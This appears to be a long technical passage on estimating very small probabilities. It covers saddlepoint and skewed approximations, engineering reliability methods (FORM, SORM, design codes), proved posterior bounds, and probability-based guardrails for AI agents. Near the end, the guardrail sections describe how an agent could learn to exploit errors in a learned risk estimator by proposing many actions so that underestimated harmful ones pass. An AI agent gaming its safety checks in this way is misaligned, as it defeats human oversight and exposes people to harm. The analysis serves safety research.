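A quantity with a heavy upper tail, such as one with a Student's t, log-normal or inverse-gamma distribution, has no cumulant generating function for any positive t, so exponential tilting can't centre its distribution on a high threshold. Even when the function exists, most probabilistic programs don't supply it, and typically return only posterior draws and the log density.

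Estimating K from draws has the same problem as counting when no draw passes the threshold x. The estimated K′(t) is a weighted average of the draws, so it cannot exceed the largest one, and the equation K′(t) = x then has no solution. Niu, Huang and colleagues report a probability of 1 when there is no valid solution, which is at least cautious.

According to Guruacharya, Tabassum and Hossain (2017), in *SINR Outage Evaluation in Cellular Networks*, the Lugannani-Rice formula is very accurate for nearly normal distributions, but for very skewed or heavy-tailed ones it can return a value that is negative or greater than 1. For example, a gamma distribution with shape 0.01 and rate 1 exceeds 1 with probability 0.0022, but the formula gives −0.013. A posterior close to this can arise in practice, when a user gives an accident rate a vague gamma prior with shape and rate 0.01 and then sees a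 year without accidents.

Guruacharya and colleagues replace the normal distribution inside the formula with a four-parameter family that allows skewness and heavier tails. This improved accuracy for wireless interference but works only when the skewness and tail weight satisfy a certain condition.

The two kinds of formula fail differently when the posterior has a second peak. In the earlier posterior with the distant lump, the probability of exceeding 6 is 10⁻⁴. Lugannani-Rice with the exact K gives 8.9 × 10⁻⁴, nine times too high. K averages over the whole distribution, so it includes the lump. The density version uses only the main peak and the threshold. At a threshold of 5 it gives 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, about 350 times too low, and nothing in the output looks wrong. At 6 the density is rising towards the lump, so its slope has the wrong sign and the formula no longer applies.

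### Skewed approximations

Recent work corrects Laplace's method for skewed posteriors. *Skewed Bernstein-von Mises theorem and skew-modal approximations* (2023) replaces the normal distribution that posteriors approach in large samples with a skewed one. *Laplace and skew-Laplace approximations for Dirichlet process mixture posterior density* (2026) applies a related correction to mixture models. Most of the theory measures accuracy by total variation and similar distances, which do not bound relative error.

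Katsevich (2023), in *The Laplace approximation accuracy in high dimensions*, multiplies the Laplace density by 1 + S, where S is a cubic polynomial based on the third derivatives of the log posterior at its peak. For the gamma posterior, S = (x − 9)³/243. The correction moves the mean from 9 to the exact value, 10. But the estimated probability that X exceeds 30 rises only from 1.3 × 10⁻¹² to 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹, which is still 130,000 times too low. In the left tail, the corrected density becomes negative, and the estimated probability that X is below 3 is −0.013, compared with an exact value of 0.0011.

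*Skew-symmetric approximations of posterior distributions* gives an approximate density that is never negative. It multiplies a symmetric fit at each point by 2w, where w is the posterior density at that point divided by the sum of the posterior densities at that point and at its mirror image across the centre. The unknown normalising constant cancels, and the correction needs no further optimisation. Since w lies between 0 and 1, the correction can shrink a tail of the symmetric fit almost to zero but can at most double it.

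The scale matters here too. On the original scale, the mirror images of rates above 30 are negative rates, which have zero density, so w is 1 and the estimate doubles to 2.6 × 10⁻¹². On the log scale, the correction lowers the estimate from 2.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is 36 times too high, to 2.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is about three times too low.

Bortolato and colleagues compared several corrections for the mean of an exponential distribution, whose posterior has a power-law tail. With six observations, the posterior probability that the true mean is more than twice the observed one is 8%. The density version of the saddlepoint formula matched this to within rounding. A cubic correction gave about 0.5%, no better than a normal approximation, and a fitted skew-normal distribution gave about 1.5%. Near the centre, the skewed approximations did better than the density formula, which becomes unreliable there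 because r approaches zero. For larger samples, the reported probabilities round to 1 in the far tail, so the comparison provides little evidence about accuracy for very rare events.

Skewed fits may be more useful as proposals for importance sampling. *Skew-symmetric approximations of posterior distributions* reports large gains in effective sample size on real data sets when they replace normal proposals. But those gains are for the posterior as a whole, and in the accident example a skewed Laplace fit on the original scale would almost never produce a rate above 30.

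## First- and second-order reliability methods in engineering

Since the 1970s, structural engineers have estimated small failure probabilities with formulas that, like saddlepoint formulas, expand around the threshold instead of the centre of the distribution. Barbato, Gu and Conte (2010) give 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁷ as typical failure probabilities for civil structures. One run of a detailed structural model can take a long time, so engineers often cannot run enough simulations to estimate these probabilities by counting failures. They instead use the *first-order reliability method* (FORM) and the *second-order reliability method* (SORM), which search for the most likely way for the structure to fail. Gerasimov and Vořechovský (2023), in *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition*, call these methods perhaps the most important results behind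 modern design codes.

### The procedure

1. Write a *limit-state function* g of the uncertain quantities, such as loads and material strengths. It is positive while the structure is safe and zero or negative when it fails.
2. Transform the uncertain quantities into independent standard normal variables u. If a quantity X is independent of the others and has cumulative distribution function F, the transformation is u = Φ⁻¹(F(X)). The probability density in the new space depends only on the distance from the origin.
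3. Find the point on the boundary g = 0 that lies nearest the origin. This *design point* has the highest density of any failure point, and its distance from the origin is the reliability index β.
4. For the first-order estimate, replace the boundary with its tangent plane at the design point. The probability beyond a plane at distance β is exactly Φ(−β), however many variables there are.
5. For the second-order estimate, measure the curvatures κ₁, κ₂ and so on of the boundary at the design point, and apply a formula published by Karl Breitung:

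P ≈ Φ(−β) × 1/√(1 + βκ₁) × 1/√(1 + βκ₂) × …

A curvature is positive if the boundary bends away from the origin, which makes the failure region smaller than the first-order estimate assumes.

Dependent quantities make step 2 harder. The Rosenblatt transformation converts them one at a time, using each quantity's distribution given the earlier ones. Meinen (2025) found that the calculated reliability of a system can depend on the order of conversion. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (2017) describes the Nataf transformation as more practical. This transformation needs only the distribution of each quantity and the correlations between them, but it assumes a normal dependence structure, which has no tail dependence.

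### A worked example

Zhao and Ono (1999), in *New Approximations for SORM*, give an example that needs little more than a calculator. A structure fails if x₁ exceeds 80 + x₂. One can think of x₁ as a load and of 80 + x₂ as the strength. The load is normal with mean 50 and standard deviation 25, and x₂ is log-normal with mean 80 and standard deviation 64. The logarithm of x₂ then has mean 4.135 and standard deviation 0.703, so

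x₁ = 50 + 25u₁ and x₂ = exp(4.135 + 0.703u₂)

Setting x₁ equal to 80 + x₂ and solving for u₁ gives the boundary:

u₁ = 1.2 + 2.5 exp(0.703u₂)

At the nearest point to the origin, the line from the origin meets the boundary at a right angle. This happens when u₁ times the slope of the boundary equals −u₂. The solution is u₁ = 2.133 and u₂ = −1.400, where the slope is 0.657. In the original units, the most likely failure combines a load of 103.3 with an x₂ of 23.3. The index is

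β = √(2.133² + 1.400²) = 2.552

and the first-order estimate is Φ(−2.552) = 5.36 × 10⁻³.

The second derivative of the boundary at this point is 0.462, so the curvature there is 0.462/(1 + 0.657²)^(3/2) = 0.270. Breitung's factor is 1/√(1 + 2.552 × 0.270) = 0.770, which gives a second-order estimate of 4.12 × 10⁻³. Zhao and Ono obtained 4.02 × 10⁻³ by numerical integration. The first-order estimate is therefore 33% too high, and the second-order estimate is 3% too high.

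### Why the failure point is a better place to expand

An older method expands g around the mean values of the inputs and divides its approximate mean by its approximate standard deviation to get an index. Der Kiureghian notes in *Structural and System Reliability* that the result depends on how the engineer writes the function. In Zhao and Ono's example, g = 80 + x₂ − x₁ has mean 110 and standard deviation 68.7, so the index is 1.60 and the estimated failure probability is 0.055. Writing the function as g = 1 − x₁/(80 + x₂) describes the same failures but gives an index of 3.44 and a probability of 3.0 × 10⁻⁴. The first estimate is about 14 times too high and the second is about 14 times too low. FORM gives the same answer for both functions because they have the same boundary. Der Kiureghian credits this solution to a 1974 paper by Hasofer and Lind.

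The difference grows further into the tail. Konakli and Sudret (2016), in *Reliability analysis of high-dimensional models using low-rank tensor approximations*, describe a beam that deflects by PL³/(4Ebh³) under a load at its middle. The load P, length L, stiffness E, width b and height h are independent and log-normal. The probability that the beam deflects by more than 9 mm is 1.07 × 10⁻⁵. Expanding around the means gives an average deflection of 2.57 mm with a standard deviation of 0.76 mm. This puts the threshold 8.4 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimated probability is 2 × 10⁻¹⁷. FORM gives the exact probability because the logarithm of the deflection is a sum of normal variables, so the boundary is a plane.

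FORM does better than a normal fit at the centre because it treats the input distribution as exact and approximates only the shape of the failure boundary. The boundary matters most near the design point. At a sideways distance v from that point, a curved boundary lies about κv²/2 further out than the tangent plane. The probability of failure there falls from Φ(−β) to Φ(−β − κv²/2), which is roughly Φ(−β) exp(−βκv²/2) when β is large. Averaging exp(−βκv²/2) over a standard normal v gives 1/√(1 + βκ), and each further sideways direction multiplies the result by a factor of the same form.

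The approximation exp(−βκv²/2) uses β as the rate at which log Φ(−β) falls. The exact rate is φ(β)/Φ(−β), which is 2.87 in the worked example. Replacing β = 2.55 with this rate inside the square root gives 4.02 × 10⁻³, which matches numerical integration to three digits.

Breitung (1984), in *Asymptotic Approximations for Multinormal Integrals*, showed that the quadratic expansion gives an asymptotically correct probability, while a linear one can leave large relative errors. The limit is taken by scaling up the whole boundary about the origin. This multiplies β by some factor and divides each curvature κ by the same factor, so βκ does not change. In the worked example, the relative error of Breitung's formula would shrink to zero as failure became rarer, but the first-order estimate would stay about 30% too high.

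### Curved boundaries and many variables

Suppose failure means leaving a sphere of radius 5 around the origin in 10 dimensions. The nearest failure point is at distance 5, so FORM estimates the failure probability as Φ(−5) = 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. The squared distance from the origin is the sum of ten squared standard normal variables, which exceeds 25 with probability 5.3 × 10⁻³, so FORM's estimate is too low by a factor of almost 19,000. Breitung's formula fails too, because the sphere bends towards the origin with curvature −1/5 in all nine sideways directions, which makes every factor 1/√(1 − 5/5) infinite.

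The tangent plane touches the sphere at one point, but every point on the sphere is equally near the origin, and failure can happen in any direction. This matters more as variables are added. With 100 variables, the typical distance from the origin is about 10, so almost every draw lies outside the sphere, yet the first-order estimate is still 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* describes how draws in high dimensions concentrate in a thin shell far from the origin. It adds that FORM may work well in many engineering problems of this kind, but that its accuracy cannot be determined from FORM alone.

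If no failure point lies closer to the origin than β, the failure region lies outside the sphere of radius β, so the probability of falling outside the sphere is an upper bound on the probability of failure. For β = 5, the bound is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ with two variables, 5.3 × 10⁻³ with ten and 0.97 with forty. The bound is useful only when there are few variables and the search has found the nearest failure point.

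Slight curvature can also cause large errors when there are many variables. Suppose there are 100 variables, β is 5, and the boundary is a paraboloid that bends towards the origin with curvature −0.02 in each of the 99 sideways directions. Its radius of curvature is 50, ten times the distance to the origin, so it is almost flat in any single direction. The true probability is about 125 times the first-order estimate. Breitung's formula multiplies that estimate by 0.9^(−49.5), or 184, so its result is almost 50% too high.

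Zhao and Ono report similar limits for their second-order formula. At a reliability index of 2, its errors became significant for 8 variables when the radius of curvature was 3.3 or less, and for 24 or more variables when the radius was 5.

### Published tests

In *Surrogate assisted active subspace and active subspace assisted surrogate*, Navaneeth and Chakraborty (2021) tested both methods on a standard function of 10, 40 and 100 uniformly distributed variables, only two of which have much influence.

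| Variables | Simulation | First order | Second order | Model runs, first order | Model runs, second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0177 | 0.57 | 0.68 | 45 | 65 |
| 40 | 0.0178 | 0.58 | 0.013 | 182 | 860 |
| 100 | 0.0180 | 0.61 | 0.0051 | 422 | 5,150 |

The location of the failures explains FORM's error better than the strong nonlinearity that Navaneeth and Chakraborty blame. In the usual form of this function, which reproduces the simulated value of 0.018, failure occurs only when the two influential variables are both near the middle of their ranges. The transformation maps the middle of a range to the origin, so the origin lies in the failure region. A half-space that contains the origin always has a probability above 0.5, which is why FORM gives 0.57 to 0.61. The test is therefore weak evidence about rare events or the effect of adding variables. It does show how the number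 of runs SORM needs grows with the number of variables n. There are n(n + 1)/2 second derivatives, and the numbers of runs in the last column equal this plus n.

Their other example, a composite beam with 20 uncertain quantities, is closer to ordinary engineering. A million simulations gave a failure probability of about 1.8 × 10⁻³. FORM gave 8.7 × 10⁻⁴, about half that, after 3,194 runs, and SORM did not converge within 10,000.

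Mansour and Olsson (2016), in *Response surface single loop reliability-based design optimization with higher-order reliability assessment*, tested designs from optimisers that rely on first-order estimates. The task was to make the side of a car as light as possible while meeting ten crash-safety limits, each with a chosen probability. They checked each design from three published FORM-based methods with a billion simulated cars. When the permitted probability of exceeding a limit was 10%, the designs exceeded the pelvic force limit with probabilities of 16% to 22%. When it was 0.135%, the actual probabilities were 0.37% to 0.62%. An optimiser tends to make such errors worse because it removes material wherever the estimate shows a spare margin.

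FORM can underestimate the probability of violating one constraint and overestimate it for another. In a smaller problem with a permitted violation probability of 0.135%, the design found with FORM violated one constraint with probability 0.35% and another with probability 0.085%.

### Several failure points

A failure boundary can come close to the origin in more than one place. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) gives a two-variable example in which failure occurs when u₂ exceeds 5 − ½(u₁ − 0.1)². This parabola has two design points, (−2.741, 0.965) and (2.916, 1.036), at distances of 2.91 and 3.09 from the origin. Using only the nearer point gives a failure probability estimate of Φ(−2.91) = 1.8 × 10⁻³. Adding the probability for the other point gives 2.82 × 10⁻³, and numerical integration gives 3.02 × 10⁻³.

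The sum works well here because the two tangent planes cut off almost separate regions. Finding all the design points is harder. The usual search follows the slope of g downhill from a starting point and stops at the first design point it reaches. Gerasimov and Vořechovský write that design points can be hard to find when g has a complicated shape, and that changing the starting point improves the chance of success but does not guarantee it. They make the same criticism of splitting, which also assumes that g falls on the way to the failure region.

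### Checking an estimate by simulation

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) asks engineers to justify their choice of method, for example by comparing it with another calculation. Under its model code, an approximate method should not overstate the reliability index by more than 5% of the target. For a target failure probability of one in a million, that allows an error of 0.24 in the index, so the true probability could be about three times the estimate. In the composite beam example, FORM overstated the index by 8%.

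Importance sampling centred on the design point is a natural check because it uses the result of the search and corrects for the shape of the boundary, but it would fail badly in the sphere example, where draws centred on one point rarely represent failures in other directions. A relative error of 10% would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ draws. Ordinary simulation would take about 19,000, because failure is much more common than the FORM estimate. A run of 1,000 ordinary draws would contain about five failures, compared with 0.0003 expected under the first-order estimate. A short run of ordinary simulation can therefore reveal a very large underestimate, although it cannot confirm that a small estimate is correct.

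Simulation checks only the probability calculation. Mansour and Olsson simulated a billion cars using formulas that other researchers had fitted to 33 computer simulations of crashes. If those formulas are inaccurate for extreme crashes, the simulated probabilities are wrong too.

### Target indices in design codes

Most engineers multiply loads and divide strengths by fixed *partial factors*, check that the reduced strength exceeds the increased load, and never calculate a reliability index. *Reliability Requirements* explains that code writers choose these factors to meet a required reliability across broad classes of design situations, under general assumptions about uncertainties and consequences.

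The European standard EN 1990 (BSI, 2002) recommends minimum values of β for three classes of structure. The table adds the corresponding probabilities Φ(−β).

| Consequences of failure | Typical structure | β for 1 year | Probability | β for 50 years | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | farm building | 4.2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Medium | home or office | 4.7 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.8 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ |
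| High | grandstand, concert hall | 5.2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.3 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The requirements for the two periods are nearly equivalent. If failures in different years are independent, the probability of failure over 50 years is about 50 times the yearly one. The conversion is only approximate because much of the uncertainty about a structure comes from properties that stay the same from year to year, such as the strength of its concrete.

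JCSS's *Target Reliability* derives its target reliability indices by balancing the cost of additional material against the resulting reduction in expected loss from failure. The yearly targets depend on the consequences of failure and the relative cost of making the structure safer. They range from 3.1, where safety is expensive and the consequences are minor, to 4.7, where safety is cheap and the consequences are large. The JCSS acknowledges that the optimal level becomes more controversial when lives are at stake, because the calculation then needs an economic value for a human life.

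For an ordinary building, the target reliability index β is 4.2 in the JCSS code and 4.7 in EN 1990, and the corresponding failure probabilities differ by a factor of ten. Both documents treat these values as conventions. Such a gap would be hard to explain if they were measured failure rates. EN 1990 states that β does not necessarily indicate how often structures fail, because that depends strongly on human error, which the partial factors do not cover. The JCSS code interprets its probabilities as degrees of belief and says that they are at best "best estimates" of frequencies. Der Kiureghian likewise treats the probability as a property of the engineer who assigns it.

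In *Target Reliability II*, Köhler (2025) calls the question "How safe is safe enough?" a calibration problem. If an engineer calibrates a new design against an accepted one, calculating both reliability indices with the same method and assumed distributions, an error that affects both equally does not change which is safer. The errors no longer cancel if the new structure has a more curved boundary, more variables or a different kind of load. Similarly, a single set of partial factors cannot give every structure the same reliability. *Reliability levels obtained by Eurocode partial factor design* calculates the reliability of many structural elements designed under EN 1990 and recommends changes to make reliability more uniform across different proportions of self-weight and variable load.

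A target index also doesn't measure how severe a failure would be. Broccardo and Royset point out in *Beyond the Design Point* that two systems can have the same failure probability but very different losses when they fail.

### What carries over to posterior inference

The methods carry over best when the posterior has a known form. The earlier example used 20 exponential losses to estimate the probability that the next loss exceeds 13.8 times the past average. The posterior of the loss rate is a gamma distribution with shape 20, and the next loss multiplied by the rate has an exponential distribution that does not depend on the rate. Both have standard distribution functions, so they are easy to transform to normal variables. The design point combines a loss rate 40% below its posterior mean with a loss that would be exceeded with probability 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ at that rate. Its distance from the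 origin is 4.03, which gives a first-order estimate of 2.8 × 10⁻⁵, close to the exact predictive probability of 2.7 × 10⁻⁵. This estimate includes the uncertainty about the rate because the method treats the rate as another random variable. The plug-in estimate, which ignores that uncertainty, is 10⁻⁶.

The approach can also handle posteriors with several known peaks. *Computing Rare Probabilities of Voltage Collapse* (2026) extends it to inputs that follow a mixture of normal distributions by taking the weighted average of the probabilities for each component. For the earlier posterior with the distant lump, this gives 0.9999 × Φ(−6) + 0.0001 × Φ(4), which is the correct 10⁻⁴. But the user has to know that the lump exists, because the search for a design point will not find it.

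The main obstacle is transforming the unknowns to normal variables. Engineers usually start with a formula for the distribution of each load and strength, but someone working with a posterior often has no such formula. Transforming a single unknown X requires its distribution function, so finding the u that corresponds to a threshold in the far tail means already knowing the probability of exceeding that threshold. With several unknowns, the Rosenblatt transformation requires the distribution function of each unknown given the ones before it.

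A user can avoid this by fitting a normal distribution to the posterior and applying FORM to the fit. The search then measures distance in fitted standard deviations, so any error in the fit carries over to the index. For the two unknowns with correlation 0.9, the mean-field fit gives an index of 9.2 for the event "X₁ exceeds 4", whose true index is 4. SORM cannot correct this error because the boundary is a plane.

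One can also keep the prior, whose transformation to standard normal variables is usually known, and treat the data as an event, as Straub and colleagues did for splitting. The posterior probability is then a ratio of two probabilities, and FORM or SORM can estimate both. When the data are precise, the boundary of the data event is often strongly curved, which can make both estimates inaccurate. Their errors cancel in the ratio only if they are similar. The density version of the saddlepoint formula is often simpler because it also uses the most probable point of the event but doesn't require transforming the posterior.

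## Comparing an estimate with a harm threshold

An estimate from any method must be compared with a harm threshold, C. Accepting every action with an estimate below C is safe only if the estimates are never too low. If an estimate may be too low by a factor of up to k, the user should accept the action only when the estimate is below C/k. For example, if C is 10⁻⁶ and the estimate may be too low by a factor of ten, it must be below 10⁻⁷.

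The margin also blocks safe actions. If estimates can be ten times too high as well as ten times too low, only actions with a true probability below 10⁻⁸ are sure to pass. Parulekar and Liu suggest that methods that err on the high side may still be preferable for audits of catastrophic risk. Their loss function can penalise underestimates more heavily than overestimates.

A margin k does not help when the estimate is zero, because zero is below C/k for every k. If 4,000 independent draws produce no occurrences, the user should instead compare the 95% upper limit, 7.5 × 10⁻⁴, with the threshold.

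A user who knows how often large errors occur need not assume the worst case. For a decision that exposes someone to the event once, the relevant factor k is the average ratio of the true probability to the estimate. Suppose a method is exactly right in 99% of cases and 1,000 times too low in the other 1%. The average ratio is 0.99 + 0.01 × 1,000, so k should be about 11, even though the typical estimate needs no correction.

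### Where the factor can come from

A proved bound is the most reliable source of k. In the earlier example of a normal fit with 10% too little variance, the fitted probability beyond six standard deviations was 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the Rényi bound limited the true value to 1.5 × 10⁻⁹, so k is about 12 for this event. A bound on total variation does not give a k, because it limits only the absolute error.

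Test problems with known answers can also show how far off an estimate might be. The user runs the method on n of them and records the worst underestimate. If the new problem resembles a random pick from the same source, the chance that its underestimate is worse than all n is at most 1/(n + 1). With 99 tests, there is up to a 1% chance of a larger underestimate, and the tests don't limit how much larger it could be. The test probabilities also have to be close to the one being estimated, because the same fit can be too low by a factor of 1.7 at three standard deviations and by a factor of 8 at six. Parulekar and Liu note that known answers are generally unavailable in deployment, so the tests usually have to use smaller or simpler systems.

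If two estimates of a probability differ by a factor r, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of √r or more. Laplace's method, applied on two scales, gave 1.3 × 10⁻¹² and 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ for the same accident probability, so at least one estimate was wrong by a factor of 14,000 or more. Agreement between estimates is weaker evidence about their error, because different methods can make similar errors. For the posterior with the distant lump, the best normal fits under reverse and forward KL both put the probability of exceeding 6 near 10⁻⁹, but the true value is 10⁻⁴. Comparing methods is most useful when they fail for different reasons, as with a formula and a sampler that starts from widely separated points.

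All three sources concern the inference and don't test the model. In the Venezuelan rainfall example, switching to a family with heavier tails raised the estimated probability of the disaster more than 3,000-fold. Perfect inference within the light-tailed family would have justified a k of 1 and still missed this difference. The sources also can't show whether the modelled event leaves out a way people could be hurt.

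### Proved bounds for probabilistic programs

For small probabilistic programs, software can compute guaranteed lower and upper bounds on a posterior probability. Beutner, Ong and Zaiser (2022) present one such tool, GuBPI, in *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming*. It computes the bounds by running a program on intervals instead of single random numbers.

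Consider a program that draws a component's failure probability x uniformly between 0 and 1 and then observes one use without a failure. The observation gives each x a weight of 1 − x. The user wants the posterior probability that x exceeds 0.75, which is exactly 0.0625. The interval method works as follows:

1. Cut the range of x into intervals, here eight of width 0.125.
2. Run the program on each interval and record the range of possible results and the range of possible weights. For x between 0.75 and 0.875, the weight lies between 0.125 and 0.25.
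3. For a lower bound, add up width times smallest weight over the intervals that certainly lie in the event. For an upper bound, add up width times largest weight over those that might. This gives 0.016 and 0.047.
4. Do the same for the opposite event, which gives 0.422 and 0.516, and combine the results. The posterior probability is at least 0.016/(0.016 + 0.516) = 0.03 and at most 0.047/(0.047 + 0.422) = 0.10.

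With 1,000 intervals the bounds tighten to 0.0622 and 0.0628. Fine intervals are also needed to bound the probability of a rare event closely. The posterior probability that x exceeds 0.999 is exactly one in a million, but its upper bound is 0.034 with eight intervals and 2 × 10⁻⁶ with 1,000.

Beutner and colleagues demonstrated GuBPI on a program about a lost pedestrian. The person starts somewhere between 0 and 3 km from home and walks random distances of up to 1 km in either direction until they get there. A step counter, accurate to about 0.1 km, shows that they walked 1.1 km, and the task is to infer where they started. Importance sampling in one software package and an MCMC algorithm in Pyro gave clearly different answers. GuBPI's bounds, which took 84 minutes to compute, ruled out Pyro's answer and were consistent with the importance sampling result.

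*Simulation-based calibration*, a standard statistical check, draws parameters from the prior, simulates data from them, runs the inference, and tests whether the ranks of the true parameters among the posterior draws are uniformly distributed. After 32 hours the check was still inconclusive because Pyro's draws were so strongly correlated. Zaiser, Murawski and Ong (2024), in *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops*, report that Pyro's algorithm seems to assume that every run of a program makes the same number of random draws. The number of steps in the pedestrian's walk varies, which apparently caused the error.

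GuBPI scales badly as the number of unknowns grows. Cutting each of ten unknowns into eight intervals gives about a billion boxes, and cutting each into 1,000 gives 10³⁰. One test model had a posterior with two peaks, of which MCMC usually finds only one. With one unknown, GuBPI detected the error in 39 seconds, while simulation-based calibration took an hour. With two unknowns, GuBPI took 4 hours and calibration took 1.5. GuBPI also struggles with programs that have many branches, because the number of possible paths becomes too large. Beutner and colleagues therefore recommend it mainly for testing inference software on small cases. They print their numerical bounds to four decimal places, so the results don't show how the tool performs near one in a million.

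GuBPI also gives no bound on how fast a tail falls. Zaiser and colleagues do this for programs whose variables are whole numbers, by finding a bound that shrinks by a constant factor with each step outwards. In their example, someone throws a die until a 6 appears, and every throw turns out to be even. Given this, the probability of needing more than n throws is exactly (1/3)ⁿ, so the probability of needing more than 13 is 6 × 10⁻⁷. A single bound of this form covers every n. Such a bound cannot exist for a power-law tail or represent how the tails of two variables are related, and the equations for finding it become too hard to solve for very large programs.

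A proof that a method is correct also doesn't rule out mistakes in the software. On one benchmark, an earlier bounding tool gave bounds of 0.55 and 0.56 on a probability, while GuBPI gave bounds of 0.0003 and 0.0004. The results of a million simulated runs were consistent with GuBPI's bounds.

### Many small risks

A limit on each action does not limit the total. If each of a million actions independently does harm with probability 10⁻⁶, the chance of at least one harm is

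1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

If every estimate is ten times too low, the true chance of at least one harm is 99.995%. Keeping each action's chance of harm below 10⁻⁸ is enough to keep the total below 1%, because the chance of at least one harm never exceeds the sum of the separate chances, whether or not they are independent. With a k of 10, each estimate then has to be below 10⁻⁹. This smaller limit requires estimates further into the tail, where errors are larger, so k may also have to rise.

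The 63% is correct only if the rate is known. If the 10⁻⁶ is an average over theories, compounding it can greatly overstate the chance of any harm, as it did for 1,000 actions in the opening example. In that case, the user should calculate the probability of any harm over the whole series of actions under each theory, then average the results.

### Guardrails based on a cautious theory

The average over theories may not satisfy someone who wants protection even if an unlikely theory turns out to be true. Bengio and colleagues compare the problem to a committee whose members hold different theories, exactly one of which is correct. If even the most pessimistic member puts the risk below the threshold, the true risk is below it. In practice, the committee must decide how implausible a theory has to be before it can be ignored.

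When observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution, Bengio and colleagues choose the theory with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted probability of harm. Once there are enough data for the true theory to have the highest posterior, this cautious theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one. Its product is at least as large as the true theory's and its posterior is no larger, so its harm probability cannot be smaller. In the opening example, the products are about 10⁻⁹ for A and 10⁻⁴ for B, so the rule picks B and estimates the probability of harm at 0.1, a thousand times the posterior average. The theorem does not give the amount of data needed.

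An agent's own choices affect what it observes, so its data are not independent. For this case Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior, however long the agent keeps observing. The reciprocal of that posterior cannot rise on average, and a classical inequality then limits the chance that it ever becomes 1/δ times its starting value. The resulting rule has three steps:

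1. Rank the theories from most to least probable.
2. Keep each theory whose posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of itself and all theories above it.
3. Use the highest harm probability that any remaining theory predicts.

If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ the result never falls below the true harm probability. The prior must give the true theory some weight, or the posterior may never settle. For example, if a coin is fair but the only theories are that it favors heads or favors tails by the same amount, the posterior swings between them forever.

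Bengio and colleagues tested these rules in a simulated game. An agent repeatedly chooses among ten options, each described by ten yes-or-no features. A hidden set of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the average reward, giving 1,024 possible theories. The game lasts up to 25 steps, but it ends early in an explosion, which counts as a death, if a reward exceeds a fixed limit. The agent favours options with high expected rewards, which are also the dangerous ones. A guardrail forbids any option whose estimated risk exceeds a threshold C, and the game stops if the guardrail forbids all ten.

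Over 10,000 games, the results depended strongly on the cut-off α. With α close to 1, the guardrail used little more than the most probable theory, rarely rejected anything, and allowed frequent deaths. This riskier play also earned more reward, until at C = 0.1 early deaths reduced the reward by more than the extra risks increased it. With α close to 0, the guardrail used many theories and rejected almost every option, so there were few deaths and little reward, even at high thresholds. Intermediate values performed much like a guardrail that uses the posterior predictive probability, which had no deaths at small thresholds and many at larger ones. The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the version with a small α, although the game violates its assumptions. A guardrail that used the true theory had almost no deaths at small thresholds but many at C = 0.1.

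With large α, the estimates were at least as high as the true risk more often than the theorem guarantees. This high overall rate came from the less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 0.5, the estimates were usually too low. An average over all actions can therefore hide errors on the actions that most need blocking.

The game provides little evidence about small thresholds. It has 1,024 theories, so a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. Even 10,000 games without a death would only put the death rate per game below about 3 × 10⁻⁴.

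### Why the weights of unlikely theories matter

The cautious rule is much more sensitive to errors in an approximate posterior than the posterior average is. In the opening example, B has a posterior of 0.001, so with α = 0.0005 the rule keeps B and estimates the harm at 0.1. If an approximation makes B's posterior ten times too small, at 0.0001, the rule drops B and the estimate falls to 10⁻⁹, while the posterior average falls from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵. The approximation changes no event's probability by more than 0.0009, so it would do very well on most checks.

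Overestimates can also make the guardrail useless. Suppose a theory predicts harm from every action and has a true posterior of 10⁻⁹. If the approximation gives it 0.001, the rule blocks every action.

Strict limits also require accurate weights for extremely improbable theories. With δ at 1%, the rule may exclude the true theory in one case in a hundred, which is far too often to support a limit of one in a million on its own. Setting δ to 10⁻⁶ with 1,024 theories that are equally likely a priori requires an α below 10⁻⁹. Sampling from the posterior would take about three billion independent draws to have a 95% chance of including a theory with a posterior of 10⁻⁹. A variational fit under reverse KL could omit that theory with almost no increase in the divergence.

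Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the set of plausible theories is "much more difficult" than approximating the posterior alone. Their open problems include how to correct conservatively for the errors of a learned risk estimator and how to ensure that the agent has not learned to exploit those errors. A margin helps with the first problem. If the weights may be ten times too small, the user can divide α by ten, which makes the guardrail more cautious.

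A fixed margin is less useful against an agent that searches for weaknesses. Suppose an estimator is more than 1,000 times too low for one action in a hundred, and an agent proposes 1,000 actions that each have a one in a thousand chance of causing harm. About ten of them pass a limit of one in a million, all because their estimates are more than 1,000 times too low. The 1% error rate from the tests is therefore a poor guide to the error rate among the actions that the guardrail accepts.

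### Whether a very small probability can mean anything

Some critics doubt that anyone can justify a probability like 10⁻⁹ for a complicated system. Ord and colleagues put the doubt into a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the analysis is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X | A), the probability of a catastrophe if its analysis has no serious flaw. Suppose this figure is 10⁻⁹, the probability of a serious flaw is 10⁻³, and the probability of a catastrophe given such a flaw is also 10⁻³. The total probability is then just over 10⁻⁶, about a thousand times the reported figure, and lowering that figure to 10⁻¹² would hardly change the total. A margin k multiplies only the reported figure, so the user has to add the risk from a flawed analysis separately and compare the sum with the threshold C.

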